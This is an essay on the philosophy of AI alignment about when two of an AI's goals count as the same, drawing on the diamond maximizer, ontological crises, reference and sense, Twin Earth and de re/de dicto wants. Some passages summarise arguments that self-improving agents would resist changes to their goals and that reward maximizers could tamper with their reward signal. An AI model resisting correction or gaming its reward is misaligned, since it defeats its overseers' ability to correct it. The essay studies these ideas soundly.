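# Individuating an AI's goals by what they refer to or by how they are represented

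## What an AI's goal is, and how its concepts can change

The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the open problem of describing a program that, given vast computing power, would make about as much diamond as physics permits. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it looks easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms, so success can be measured by counting them.

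Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the site that carried Yudkowsky's puzzle, describes a case in which designers know about atoms but nothing smaller, and build an AI whose model of the world treats atoms as basic. The model represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the objects it bonds with. The AI's goal is a rule that counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four others of the same type. Later the AI learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and nothing in it has type 6. Does the AI still have the same goal?

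On the Arbital account, a sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, and would go on making diamonds. But the AI's original rule for identifying diamonds doesn't mention protons, and if the AI applies it literally to the new model, it will count zero diamonds however many there are. The six-proton rule is a repaired wording of the same goal if we identify the goal by what it refers to, diamond. If we identify it by how the AI represented diamond, the old goal is gone and the six-proton rule is a new goal that resembles it.

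### What a goal can be in an AI

A goal, in the broadest sense, is whatever a system's choices are directed at. Decision theorists make this precise with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number measuring how much the agent wants it. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* point out that this number may have nothing to do with the agent's pleasure or welfare.

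*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) expresses the function as U: O₀ → ℝ, where O₀ is the set of states in the agent's model and ℝ is the real numbers. For the diamond AI, U(s) is the number of type-6 objects in state s that bond with exactly four other type-6 objects. The function's inputs are states of the model, not of the world, so if the model changes, the function may have no inputs left.

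A designer could avoid this by having the AI maximize a reward signal, a number that arrives through an input channel. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way. The channel stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about atoms, so the goal never needs translating. But de Blanc notes that the signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers care about, and the agent may seek to manipulate it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess robot with an internal register that records its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the register as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reward maximizers aside partly for this reason, and uses "goal system" for a utility function over states of affairs.

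Most AI systems now in use fit neither description neatly. Nobody writes down the goal of such a system. Instead, training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its behaviour scores well, which leaves it disposed to steer towards some outcomes and away from others. The reward helps to shape this disposition, but the trained system may be pursuing the reward, what the reward was meant to track, or something else that correlated with both in training.

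Omohundro allowed that designers may leave a system's goals implicit in its algorithm, but he expected this to be temporary. A system that can modify itself has reason to work out what its goals are, so that later versions will serve them. It also has reason to make its preferences consistent, because an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste time and energy. He concluded that self-improving systems would come to behave as maximizers of an explicit utility function.

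*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the assumption that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. Bostrom (2012) makes a related point about inconsistent beliefs in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he says that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers may have little to gain from removing every inconsistency. The question of when two goals are the same is still clearest for utility functions. With a learned disposition, one has to find the system's concepts before asking whether they have changed. Arbital notes that designers could know exactly what diamond is and still not know how to find it inside the AI's model.

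### Concepts and what they pick out

Suppose a robot sorts parcels in a warehouse. Its *concept* of a fragile parcel is what it uses to send some parcels to a padded shelf and the rest elsewhere. This could be a line of code or a pattern of activity in a neural network.

The robot's *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and states that make up its model of the warehouse, such as parcels, shelves, weights and positions. This is the computer scientist's sense of the word, which concerns how a particular system represents reality. Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis on the diamond problem and related problems, distinguishes the two senses.

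The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it actually picks out. Its *intension* is the rule that determines what it would pick out in each possible situation. Suppose packers put a red sticker on every parcel that contains glass, and on no others. Then "parcel with a red sticker" and "parcel that contains glass" have the same extension. Their intensions differ, because if a packer ran out of stickers, a parcel containing glass but lacking a sticker would fit the second concept and not the first.

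Goals have extensions and intensions too. A robot with the goal of protecting stickered parcels and a robot with the goal of protecting glass will behave the same way as long as the packers put stickers on all the glass parcels and no others. A system can also represent the same thing in more than one way. A robot may represent one parcel both as "the parcel on shelf 4" and as "the parcel that came at noon" without having worked out that they are the same parcel.

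### Refinement, redrawn boundaries and replacement

Some changes to a system's concepts can disrupt its goals much more than others. In a *refinement*, the system splits one category into several without moving anything across the old boundary. The robot might divide fragile parcels into light and heavy ones. Every parcel that counted as fragile still does, and the instruction to put fragile parcels on the padded shelf still has an obvious meaning, although the robot can now treat the two groups differently.

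A *redrawn boundary* leaves the system with new categories that cut across the old ones. Suppose the robot learns that breakages depend more on packing than on contents, and begins to sort parcels into well packed and badly packed. The well-packed group now includes some fragile parcels along with sturdy ones. If the robot keeps only the new categories, no combination of them picks out the fragile parcels, and someone has to decide what the instruction about fragile parcels now requires.

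In a *replacement*, the new model contains none of the old categories. The warehouse might install software that models the building as a fine grid of densities and forces, with no parcels in it. The utility function is then undefined for every state of the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and he holds that the agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goals.

A single discovery can combine these changes. Nuclear physics replaces the diamond AI's basic objects, and once the AI has rebuilt a category of carbon, it will find that carbon comes in several isotopes, which is a refinement. Pärnpuu argues that researchers have treated several problems of unequal difficulty as one. These range from easy cases, where a simple law links each old category to a new one, to hard cases, where the two models are incommensurable.

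An AI's concepts can change without a revolution in physics. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an alignment researcher, described an increase in a system's capability as itself a change, and presumably an improvement, in its model of the world. If he is right, a system's concepts will shift whenever it becomes more capable. Arbital similarly argues that an AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what they are made of.

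### Why an agent would keep its goals

Designers care whether a goal survives such changes. Pärnpuu gives the example of a program that analyses gene sequences. Its designers want it to absorb new discoveries in genetics and still do the analysis they built it for. They also want to predict what it will do. Bostrom observes that if designers can make a system stably pursue a chosen goal, they can predict that it will pursue that goal, even when they cannot foresee its methods. But that prediction is of little use if nobody can tell whether the upgraded system has the goal they chose.

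Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. An agent uses its present goal to rank its options by their expected results, and one of those options is to change the goal. If the agent did so, it would work towards something else in future and would probably achieve less of what its present goal favours. Judged by the present goal, the change is usually a bad option, so the agent has reason to prevent it.

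In his extreme case, an arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to burn books, so the agent ends up acting against everything it set out to do. The same reasoning applies to milder changes. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist an added interest in checkers because it would then play less chess.

Bostrom calls the resulting motive goal-content integrity. He restricts it to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake, because any intelligent agent will drop and adopt subgoals as it learns. He also suggests that the motive is in a sense more fundamental than survival, since software agents that can copy themselves, swap memories and download skills need not care about any particular copy. He thinks it may sometimes be better to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. On that proposal,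 whether two goals are the same would help determine whether an agent had survived.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. Omohundro's include an agent short of storage, which might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use, and an agent that adopts a desire for retribution to deter attackers. Bostrom adds agents that change their goals to win the trust of others, and agents with a final goal about their own goals, such as becoming compassionate. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes further scenarios, and in most of them, whether the agent chooses to change its goals depends on how intelligent it is.

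Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and identified its assumptions. They concluded that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function. An agent that used its future utility function instead might welcome a switch to a goal that was easier to achieve.

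All of this assumes that one can tell a changed goal from an unchanged one, which is manageable while the model stays fixed. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) counts a successor's function as materially different if it leads the successor to choose actions that no longer maximize the value of the original function. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent builds petrol cars before a button is pressed. Changing the reward for electric cars does not affect its choices as long as the new reward is below 2. At exactly 2, the successor might build either kind of car. The original function gives that prospect a lower score, so the agent avoids the change. Two functions with different numbers can therefore count as the same goal for this purpose. However, the test applies the original function to the successor's results, so it works only if those results are states that the original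 function can score.

### Bostrom's footnote

Bostrom lists situations in which an agent may intentionally change its own final goals. In footnote 9 of his paper, at the end of that list, he adds that an agent which adopts a new ontology may also alter how it represents its goal, so as to "transpose" the earlier version into the new terms. He refers the reader to de Blanc and does not discuss the case further.

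Judging by its wording, the note is probably not another exception to goal-content integrity, though its position might suggest that it is. It describes a change in the agent's representation, and an agent would bother to transpose its old representation only if it was trying to keep something.

Bostrom therefore needs the goal and its representation to be different things. If they were the same, every new ontology would bring a new goal, and goal-content integrity would give the diamond AI a reason to avoid learning nuclear physics. Yet Bostrom argues in the next section of his paper that agents will tend to value information because it helps them achieve their goals. If instead a goal could survive any change of representation, the AI could replace carbon with gold in its old rule and still count as having kept its goal. Some transpositions must therefore preserve the goal while others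 do not, and Bostrom gives no criterion for telling them apart. He also distinguishes between people changing their beliefs about their values and changing the values themselves, and again relies on the reader to recognise the difference.

De Blanc does not supply the missing criterion either. He offers a procedure for translating a utility function from one model to another, calls it ad hoc, and judges its output on a small example by whether it agrees with intuition.

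The omission matters more because, for the diamond AI, the plausible transpositions disagree. The AI could count as diamond every nucleus with six protons that bonds with four others like it. It could use the same rule but exclude atoms with extra neutrons. Or it could count only carbon atoms that have no parts, and find that the universe contains none. All three rules fit everything the AI used to count as diamond, because in its old model all carbon atoms were alike and none had parts.

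The AI can't yet choose a successor by asking which one its current utility function rates highest, as the goal-preservation argument suggests, because that function scores states of the atomic model and the outcomes the AI now has to compare are states of the nuclear one. Everitt and colleagues identified the condition that the agent judge the future by its current utility function, but this condition has no definite meaning here until someone decides how to translate that function into the new terms. That decision already requires a view about which of the candidate rules is the same goal.

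## Four standards for calling two goals the same

To say which of the diamond AI's candidate rules keeps its old goal, one needs a standard for when two goals are the same. There are at least four to choose from. From coarse to fine, two goals could count as the same if they have:

- the *same extension*: as things actually are, they pick out the same outcomes;
- the *same intension*: they pick out the same outcomes in every possible situation;
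- the *same way of representing*: they also present those outcomes to the system in the same way;
- the *same encoding*: the system also stores them as the same code or the same pattern of numbers.

Extension and intension have a simple formal statement. Let W be the set of possible situations and O the set of outcomes. A goal g is then a function from situations to sets of outcomes, where g(w) contains the outcomes that satisfy the goal in situation w. Write @ for the situation as it actually is. For two goals g and h:

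same extension: g(@) = h(@)

same intension: g(w) = h(w) for every w in W

Because @ is one of the situations in W, goals with the same intension always have the same extension, but the converse is false. This simple version only sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, while a full utility function ranks them. The definitions also apply to utility functions if g(w) stands for the ranking in situation w.

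### Three pairs of goals

A stock example in philosophy supposes that every creature with a heart has kidneys and every creature with kidneys has a heart. In a version of this example, a flood hits a zoo that holds a dog, a horse, a goose and a jellyfish. One rescue robot has the goal that every creature with a heart survives, and another has the goal that every creature with kidneys survives. An outcome specifies which of the four animals survive, so there are 2⁴ = 16 outcomes. The dog, the horse and the goose have both organs, and the jellyfish has neither. Two outcomes satisfy the heart goal, the one in which all four animals survive and the one in which only the jellyfish dies. The same two satisfy the kidney goal, so the goals have the same extension.

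Now suppose the fourth enclosure holds a laboratory-bred animal with a heart and no kidneys. The heart goal is satisfied only if all four animals survive, while the kidney goal still allows the fourth to drown. The two goals therefore have different intensions, although nobody could have discovered this by watching which animals the robots saved at the original zoo.

Two goals can also differ only in their encoding. Suppose an AI's utility function uses only the values 0, ½ and 1, and an engineer converts these from floating-point numbers to pairs of integers, so that ½ becomes (1, 2). The stored bits change, but every outcome keeps its value and the AI still represents outcomes through the same concepts.

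The engineer does have to be careful, because binary arithmetic can't represent 0.1 exactly. A computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 in the usual 64-bit format gets slightly more than 0.3. Suppose an AI that calculates with fractions is indifferent between an outcome worth 3/10 and a combination worth 1/10 plus 2/10. After a careless conversion to the 64-bit format, it would prefer the combination. Its ranking of outcomes would be different, so the old and new goals would fail even the extension standard.

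The example of Hesperus and Phosphorus falls between these two cases. The ancient Greeks called a bright body in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright body in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. One AI could have the goal of putting a probe in orbit around Hesperus, and another the goal of putting one in orbit around Phosphorus.

In 1892 the logician Gottlob Frege asked how "the evening star is the morning star" can be informative when "the evening star is the evening star" is not, since both statements relate the planet Venus to itself. He answered that a name has a *reference*, the thing it stands for, and a *sense*, the way it presents that thing. Someone can grasp the senses of both names without knowing that the names refer to the same planet.

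Names with the same reference are usually interchangeable. *Frege's Problem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too. But such names seem not to be interchangeable in reports of what someone believes or wants. Lois Lane may want to have dinner with Superman but not with Clark Kent. Philosophers disagree about whether the names really fail to be interchangeable in these reports or only seem to. But reports of an AI's goals raise the same difficulty. An AI that wants its probe to reach Hesperus may turn down a free trip to Phosphorus, though both names refer to Venus.

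Whether the two probe goals have the same intension depends on how names work. If "Hesperus" is short for "the bright body in the evening sky", then in a situation where Mars shines there instead, the Hesperus goal is about Mars. Saul Kripke argued against the view that names are short for descriptions in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that an unknown man called Schmidt really found the proof and Gödel stole it. On the description view, people who say "Gödel" have been talking about Schmidt, which Kripke thought plainly wrong. He proposed that a name refers through a chain of use that leads back to an original naming. He also held that a name is a *rigid designator*, meaning that it picks out the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. On his account,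 Hesperus would still be Venus even if Venus had never shone in the evening, so the two probe goals have the same intension.

| Pair of goals | Same extension? | Same intension? | Same way of representing? | Same encoding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save creatures with hearts; save creatures with kidneys | Yes | No | No | No |
| Orbit Hesperus; orbit Phosphorus | Yes | Yes, on Kripke's account of names | No | No |
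| One utility function in two number formats | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Twin Earth and the goal of more water

A thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975 suggests that two goals can agree on a fine standard and still differ on a coarser one, although the table makes this look impossible. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks, tastes and behaves just like water but isn't H₂O. In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers, a philosopher of mind and language, applies the story to thoughts. Oscar, on Earth, believes that water is wet. His twin on Twin Earth has no such belief, because the twin's thoughts are about XYZ.

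Suppose engineers on Earth build an AI with the goal of more water, and their counterparts on Twin Earth build an AI that matches it bit for bit. The two goals have the same encoding and, as far as either AI can detect, both represent their object as the clear drinkable liquid in the rivers. But on Putnam's view the goals have different extensions, because the AI on Earth succeeds only if there is more H₂O and the AI on Twin Earth only if there is more XYZ. Putnam added that this would already have been true in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. A concept's reference can depend on the samples its users have been in contact with, even if they don't know what makes those samples alike.

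Something similar happens in practice when an engineer copies the warehouse robot's software to a second building. In the copy, an instruction to guard the parcel on shelf 4 refers to a different parcel, though the code is the same. Two systems with identical code can therefore have different goals, so the four standards run from coarse to fine only if we hold fixed what the system's representations refer to.

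One could reply that the two water AIs do want the same thing: plenty of whatever the local rivers contain. They would say the same things and run the same calculations. Putnam's verdict and this reply both seem partly right, and Chalmers's version of *two-dimensional semantics* accommodates both.

### Two kinds of intension

The definition of same intension left an ambiguity in the phrase "in situation w". It could mean that w is how our world has turned out to be. Or it could mean that w is a way things might have been, given how our world did turn out. Let G(v, w) be the set of outcomes that satisfy a goal in situation w, supposing that v is how things actually turned out. Chalmers's two intensions are then:

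primary intension: the function that takes each v to G(v, v)

secondary intension: the function that takes each w to G(@, w)

For the primary intension, we suppose the rivers turn out to hold XYZ and ask what "water" would then refer to. It would refer to XYZ. For the secondary intension, we keep the fact that the rivers hold H₂O and ask what would count as water if they had held XYZ. According to Kripke and Putnam, it would still be H₂O. Two other goals help show the difference. One AI wants more H₂O under that description. Another wants more of whatever liquid fills the rivers, and would accept any liquid that did so.

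| Goal | If the rivers turn out to hold XYZ (primary) | If the rivers in fact hold H₂O but had held XYZ instead (secondary) |
|---|---|---|
| More water | More XYZ | More H₂O |
| More H₂O | More H₂O | More H₂O |
| More of whatever fills the rivers | More XYZ | More XYZ |

The water goal is the same as the H₂O goal by secondary intension and the same as the river-filler goal by primary intension. The goals of the two AIs on Earth and Twin Earth have the same primary intension but different secondary intensions. Chalmers observes in *Two-Dimensional Semantics* that "water" and "H₂O" have the same extension and the same Kripkean intension, but could have turned out to differ in extension.

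Both intensions affect what an AI would do. Suppose the AIs don't yet know what the rivers contain, and each can buy either a machine that makes H₂O or a machine that makes XYZ. The water AI has reason to pay for a chemical test first. The H₂O AI doesn't, because it already knows which machine it wants. Now suppose the test finds H₂O, and someone offers to drain the rivers and refill them with a larger volume of XYZ. The river-filler AI has reason to accept, but the water AI has reason to refuse, because it would lose all its water. Primary intension matters while an agent is finding out which situation it is in, and secondary intension matters when it considers changing that situation. The water goal differs from the river-filler goal in roughly the way that wanting a particular thing differs from wanting whatever fits a description.

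According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, David Lewis, Frank Jackson and Chalmers all used a general framework of this kind to isolate a part of meaning that speakers can know without empirical investigation. "Water = H₂O" seems to be an obstacle, because it is necessarily true and yet took chemistry to discover. On the two-dimensional account, the sentence has a secondary intension that is true in every situation and a primary intension that is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* contrasts Chalmers and Jackson's epistemic reading of the framework with Robert Stalnaker's "metasemantic" reading, which concerns what a sentence would have meant had speakers used it in another world.

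According to Chalmers, a primary intension is reflected in how a rational thinker would classify each scenario after considering it, and the thinker need not be able to write it down as a description. This makes the idea easier to apply to trained networks, which seldom contain a written definition of anything, but it leaves open how to tell a considered judgment from a mistake.

The table of three pairs needs a qualification. The two probe goals have the same secondary intension, but their primary intensions differ because astronomers might have found that Hesperus and Phosphorus were two planets. Two goals can also share both intensions and still be represented differently. In plane geometry, a triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles, so the goal of drawing an equilateral triangle and the goal of drawing an equiangular one share both intensions. An AI that hasn't worked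 out the proof could still have one goal without the other.

### When two descriptions give one outcome

Decision theory may look as if it avoids these problems, because it ranks outcomes and not words. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(o(a, s))

where the sum runs over possible states s, P(s) is the probability of a state, and o(a, s) is the outcome of doing a in that state. But before using the formula, someone has to list the outcomes, and so has to decide when two descriptions give one outcome.

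Suppose an AI assigns utility 10 to its probe orbiting Hesperus and 0 to every other outcome. It is sure that Hesperus and Phosphorus are two planets. Rocket A has a 0.6 chance of reaching Hesperus, and rocket B has a 0.9 chance of reaching Phosphorus. If reaching Hesperus and reaching Phosphorus are different outcomes, rocket A has an expected utility of 6 and rocket B has an expected utility of 0. If they are the same outcome, rocket B has an expected utility of 9, and choosing rocket A is a mistake by the AI's own utility function. The expected utility formula does not determine which calculation is right.

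Chalmers, in *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* (2011), argues that the things to which we assign probabilities can't be individuated by reference alone. He rejects *referentialism*, the view that a belief about Hesperus and the corresponding belief about Phosphorus have the same object because they attribute the same property to the same planet. In an earlier version of the argument, *Probability and Propositions*, he supposes that Utterson knows Dr Jekyll to have a property P. One in ten people with P have schizophrenia, and nine in ten people with both P and a second property, Q, do. Utterson's *credence*, or degree of belief, that Jekyll has schizophrenia is therefore 0.1, and it would rise to 0.9 if he learned that Jekyll had Q. He then sees that Mr Hyde has Q. Since Jekyll is Hyde, referentialism implies that Utterson has learned that Jekyll has Q and should raise his credence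 to 0.9, even though he has no evidence that the two are the same man.

Chalmers's other main case simplifies a real literary mystery. Someone wrote letters to Californian newspapers in the 1980s as "Wanda Tinasky", and the scholar Don Foster compared them with texts by Thomas Pynchon and by a poet called Tom Hawkins. In Chalmers's version, Foster begins with a credence of 0.5 that Tinasky is Hawkins. He then finds evidence that has probability 0.99 if she is and 0.01 if she is not, so his credence should rise to 0.99. Referentialism cannot make sense of this reasoning, because if "Tinasky is Hawkins" has the same content as "Tinasky is Tinasky", Foster should have been certain of it before he saw any evidence.

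A referentialist could blame the theory of probability. Chalmers considers this the worst response, because his argument assumes only that evidence can raise a rational person's credence in an identity, and the history of science has many examples of this. A better reply is that probability theory idealises. It already requires certainty about every logical truth, however complicated, so perhaps it also requires certainty about every true identity. This reply may have merit in epistemology, but it is little help in predicting an AI, because the AI that turns down rocket B falls short of the ideal and its choice still needs an explanation.

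Referentialists more often appeal to *guises*. On this view there is one proposition, and Utterson has different credences in it under different guises. Fitts defends referentialism against Chalmers and argues that Chalmers has mischaracterised it. For an account of goals, though, appealing to guises concedes most of what matters to the view that representation counts. If an agent's credences vary with the guise, so do its choices, and anyone who wants to predict those choices has to know the guises.

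Mahtani (2024), in *The Objects of Credence*, draws out the consequences for fields that use credences. She starts with Tom, who doesn't know that George Orwell and Eric Blair are the same man, and so has a high credence that George Orwell is a writer but a low credence that Eric Blair is. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, calls such credence claims *opaque*, because it matters which name one uses. She argues that the states, outcomes and actions in a decision table are all in an opaque context. According to Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, she extends the claim to preferences, which would make preferences *hyperintensional*, meaning that they can differ between things that are the same in every possible situation.

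When a goal mentions people, what it recommends can depend on how those people are picked out. Suppose either Ann or Bob holds a winning ticket, with equal probability. One policy pays 10 to the ticket holder and nothing to the other player, and a second policy pays 4 to each. Ann and Bob each expect 5 from the first policy and 4 from the second, so the first looks better for everyone. But if we list the same two people as "the holder" and "the other player", the other player gets 0 from the first policy and 4 from the second. An AI with the goal of improving everyone's prospects would need to know which list to use. Economists rely on a similar principle, the ex ante Pareto principle, which Mahtani argues is incoherent as it stands. She proposes revising it so that, roughly, it applies only if every eligible way of picking people out gives the same verdict. Bovens objects that the revised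 principle fails to apply in some cases where it should. In her *Replies to commentators* (2024), Mahtani agrees that there are such cases but sees no way to restore the original principle.

List (2024), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, offers a way to keep the standard mathematics. He starts with a set of sentences and picks out the combinations that are *tenable* for the agent, meaning the agent can't rule them out. Each complete tenable combination counts as a "world". With the two sentences about Orwell and Blair, Tom has four worlds: both are writers, only Orwell is, only Blair is, or neither is. Tom can assign these worlds probabilities of 0.1, 0.7, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 1. His credence that Orwell is a writer is then 0.8, and his credence that Blair is a writer is 0.1.

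If we define goals over List's worlds, the Hesperus AI and the Phosphorus AI have different goals at first. When they learn that Hesperus and Phosphorus are one planet, the worlds that separate their goals are no longer possible for them, and the goals coincide, which seems right. But whether two goals are the same then depends on what the agent knows. List considers the worry that his account leaves us no good way to say when two people recognise the same possibilities, and answers that we can compare them if we hold the set of sentences fixed. This works for an AI that has learned a new fact, but if an AI's whole ontology has been replaced, there may be few shared sentences left to compare. Mahtani welcomes the framework but asks what rationality would still require if an agent's whims could settle which combinations are tenable.

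### Preferences that depend on the frame

Tom and Utterson don't know that they are dealing with one man. But the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued that an agent can rationally prefer an outcome under one description to the same outcome under another, even when it knows that the outcome is the same. This conflicts with the *extensionality principle* of orthodox decision theory, which holds that rational preferences don't depend on how one frames an outcome.

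Bermúdez's example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who could sail to Troy only if he sacrificed his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and says that they are between framed outcomes, not between the outcomes themselves. If he is right, a goal must include its frame, and the extension standard is too coarse even for an agent that knows which descriptions refer to the same thing.

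Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, replies that Agamemnon can't confine each preference to its own frame once he knows that both frames describe one outcome. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, thinks the preferences are less specific than Bermúdez assumes. A person who prefers coffee to tea can still choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee, because the preference holds only if all else is equal. Similarly, Agamemnon prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, all else being equal, but he has to weigh everything together when he decides. Zultan (2022) argues that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, points out that the frames in psychological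 experiments sometimes aren't equivalent.

These replies make a good case against reading a framing effect as a goal directed at a frame. They also suggest two explanations for an AI that has learned that Hesperus is Phosphorus but still pays more to reach Hesperus. It may have failed to use what it knows, or it may care about something else that goes with the name, such as launching in the evening. In the second case, the outcome "orbits Venus" was too coarse, and we should include the launch time in it.

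Lau makes a similar move for cases where a frame affects results. If a project succeeds only when a person approaches it with the right mindset, then the object of choice is the project together with the mindset, and extensionality still holds. But if outcomes are divided finely enough, any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, and attributing a utility function to an AI then predicts nothing. Omohundro's agent, for example, has circular preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago. These preferences are inconsistent only if being in Memphis is the same outcome whichever city the agent has just left. If "Memphis after New York" and "Memphis after Chicago" are different outcomes, the agent can drive in circles with consistent preferences.

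### What each standard costs

The extension standard lets a designer rewrite, compress or translate a goal, provided that it still picks out the same outcomes. But it merges the heart goal and the kidney goal, as well as other goals that agree throughout training and diverge later. It also merges all goals that nothing can satisfy. Building a perpetual-motion machine and finding the largest prime number would be the same goal, although an AI would pursue them in very different ways.

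The same-intension standard distinguishes the goal about hearts from the goal about kidneys. It also distinguishes the goal about a perpetual-motion machine from the goal about the largest prime, if we admit situations with different laws of physics. But it still counts goals that are impossible in every situation as the same, such as finding the largest prime and squaring the circle with ruler and compass. It also requires a choice between primary and secondary intension, which differ for water, and nobody can inspect an AI's verdicts in every possible situation.

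Ways of representing explain why the Hesperus AI turned down rocket B, but a system's ways of representing change constantly, often for the better. On this standard, an AI that finds a more efficient representation of diamond has a new goal, even if the new representation picks out the same stones. Ways of representing are also hard to count. Kripke described a man called Peter who hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician and doesn't realise they are the same person. Peter represents one man in two ways under one name, so a search for a single label inside an AI might miss such a difference.

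Encoding is the easiest standard to check, since an engineer can compare two files. But under this standard, every change of number format produces a new goal, and the Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that a goal could change even if the file stayed the same.

Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals helps somewhat in choosing among these standards. An agent that judges changes by their expected results has no reason to resist a new number format that leaves every result the same, so the argument can't be about encodings. The agent also needs two goals to agree only in the situations it considers possible, not in every possible situation. If a rescue robot were certain that hearts and kidneys always go together, it would expect the same results from either goal and might swap one for the other to save a little memory. Its designers may consider more situations possible than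 it does, which would give them reason to object to a swap the robot regards as harmless.

All of this assumes that both goals are functions on the same W and O. The diamond AI's move to nuclear physics breaks that assumption, and the equation g(w) = h(w) is then neither true nor false. The extension standard only asks whether both rules pick out the same stones in the actual world, but applying it still requires knowing what the old rule picked out. If contact with real diamonds fixed the old rule's reference, as Putnam's account of water would suggest, it picked out diamonds, and the six-proton rule preserves its extension. If the old rule referred to whatever fitted the description "partless atom bonded to four others of its type", it picked out nothing, and a rule that counts nothing as a diamond preserves its extension.

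## Wanting a particular thing and wanting whatever fits a description

The diamond AI's old rule might have been about a certain kind of stone, or about whatever fitted its description. A similar choice arises with the sentence "I want a sloop", a sloop being a sailing boat with one mast. The speaker may want a certain boat, such as the one for sale in the harbour, or may want to own a sloop without caring which. The philosopher W. V. Quine discussed the sentence in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), and described the speaker who doesn't care which as seeking "mere relief from slooplessness". In logical notation, where ∃x means "there is an x such that", the two wants are:

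a certain sloop: ∃x (x is a sloop, and I want x)

relief from slooplessness: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop, and I have x)

Philosophers now call wanting a certain sloop *de re*, Latin for "about the thing", and wanting relief from slooplessness *de dicto*, "about what is said". If the boat in the harbour sinks, only the speaker with the de dicto want can still get what they want, by trying another harbour. Quine drew the same contrast for a man called Witold who wishes for a president, since he may have a candidate in mind or may only want his country to have a form of government with a president.

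Quine used a story about belief to explain a difficulty with de re attitudes. Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and thinks he is a spy. Ralph has also seen a grey-haired pillar of the community at the beach and thinks he is not a spy. Ralph doesn't realize that they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. It seems right to say that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. But that person is Ortcutt, and Ralph sincerely denies that Ortcutt is a spy.

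Quine's solution was to distinguish two relations. One connects a believer with a whole proposition, and whether it holds can depend on how the proposition is worded. The other connects a believer, an object and an attribute. Ralph believes spyhood *of* Ortcutt, and this holds whatever we call Ortcutt. Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine denied that Ralph thereby contradicts himself, because Ralph doesn't believe of anyone that he both is and isn't a spy. Quine treated wishing and striving in the same way.

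An AI's goals can conflict as Ralph's beliefs do. The warehouse robot might aim to deliver the parcel on shelf 4 and to send back the parcel that came at noon, without knowing that they are the same parcel. It then has two de re goals for that parcel and can't achieve both, but an engineer who checked the stored goals for consistency would find nothing wrong.

### Which coat, and in whose words

Quine assumed that if someone wants a particular thing, any correct description of that thing will do in a report of the want. Fodor (1970), in *The Linguistic Description of Opaque Contexts*, argued that this mixes two distinctions, which her sentence "Charley wants to buy a coat like Bill's" illustrates. The want is *specific* if Charley has a particular coat in mind. The description is *opaque* if Charley himself thinks of what he wants as like Bill's coat, and replacing it with another description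 may then make the report false. It is *transparent* if the words are only the speaker's, in which case any other correct description would serve. The two distinctions can combine in four ways.

| | Charley thinks of it as like Bill's (opaque) | Only the speaker does (transparent) |
|---|---|---|
| One particular coat (specific) | He wants the coat in a shop window, and wants it as a coat like Bill's | He wants the coat in the window, but has no idea what Bill's coat looks like |
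| Any coat of the kind (non-specific) | He admired Bill's coat and wants one like it | He has settled on a kind of coat, not knowing that Bill's is of that kind |

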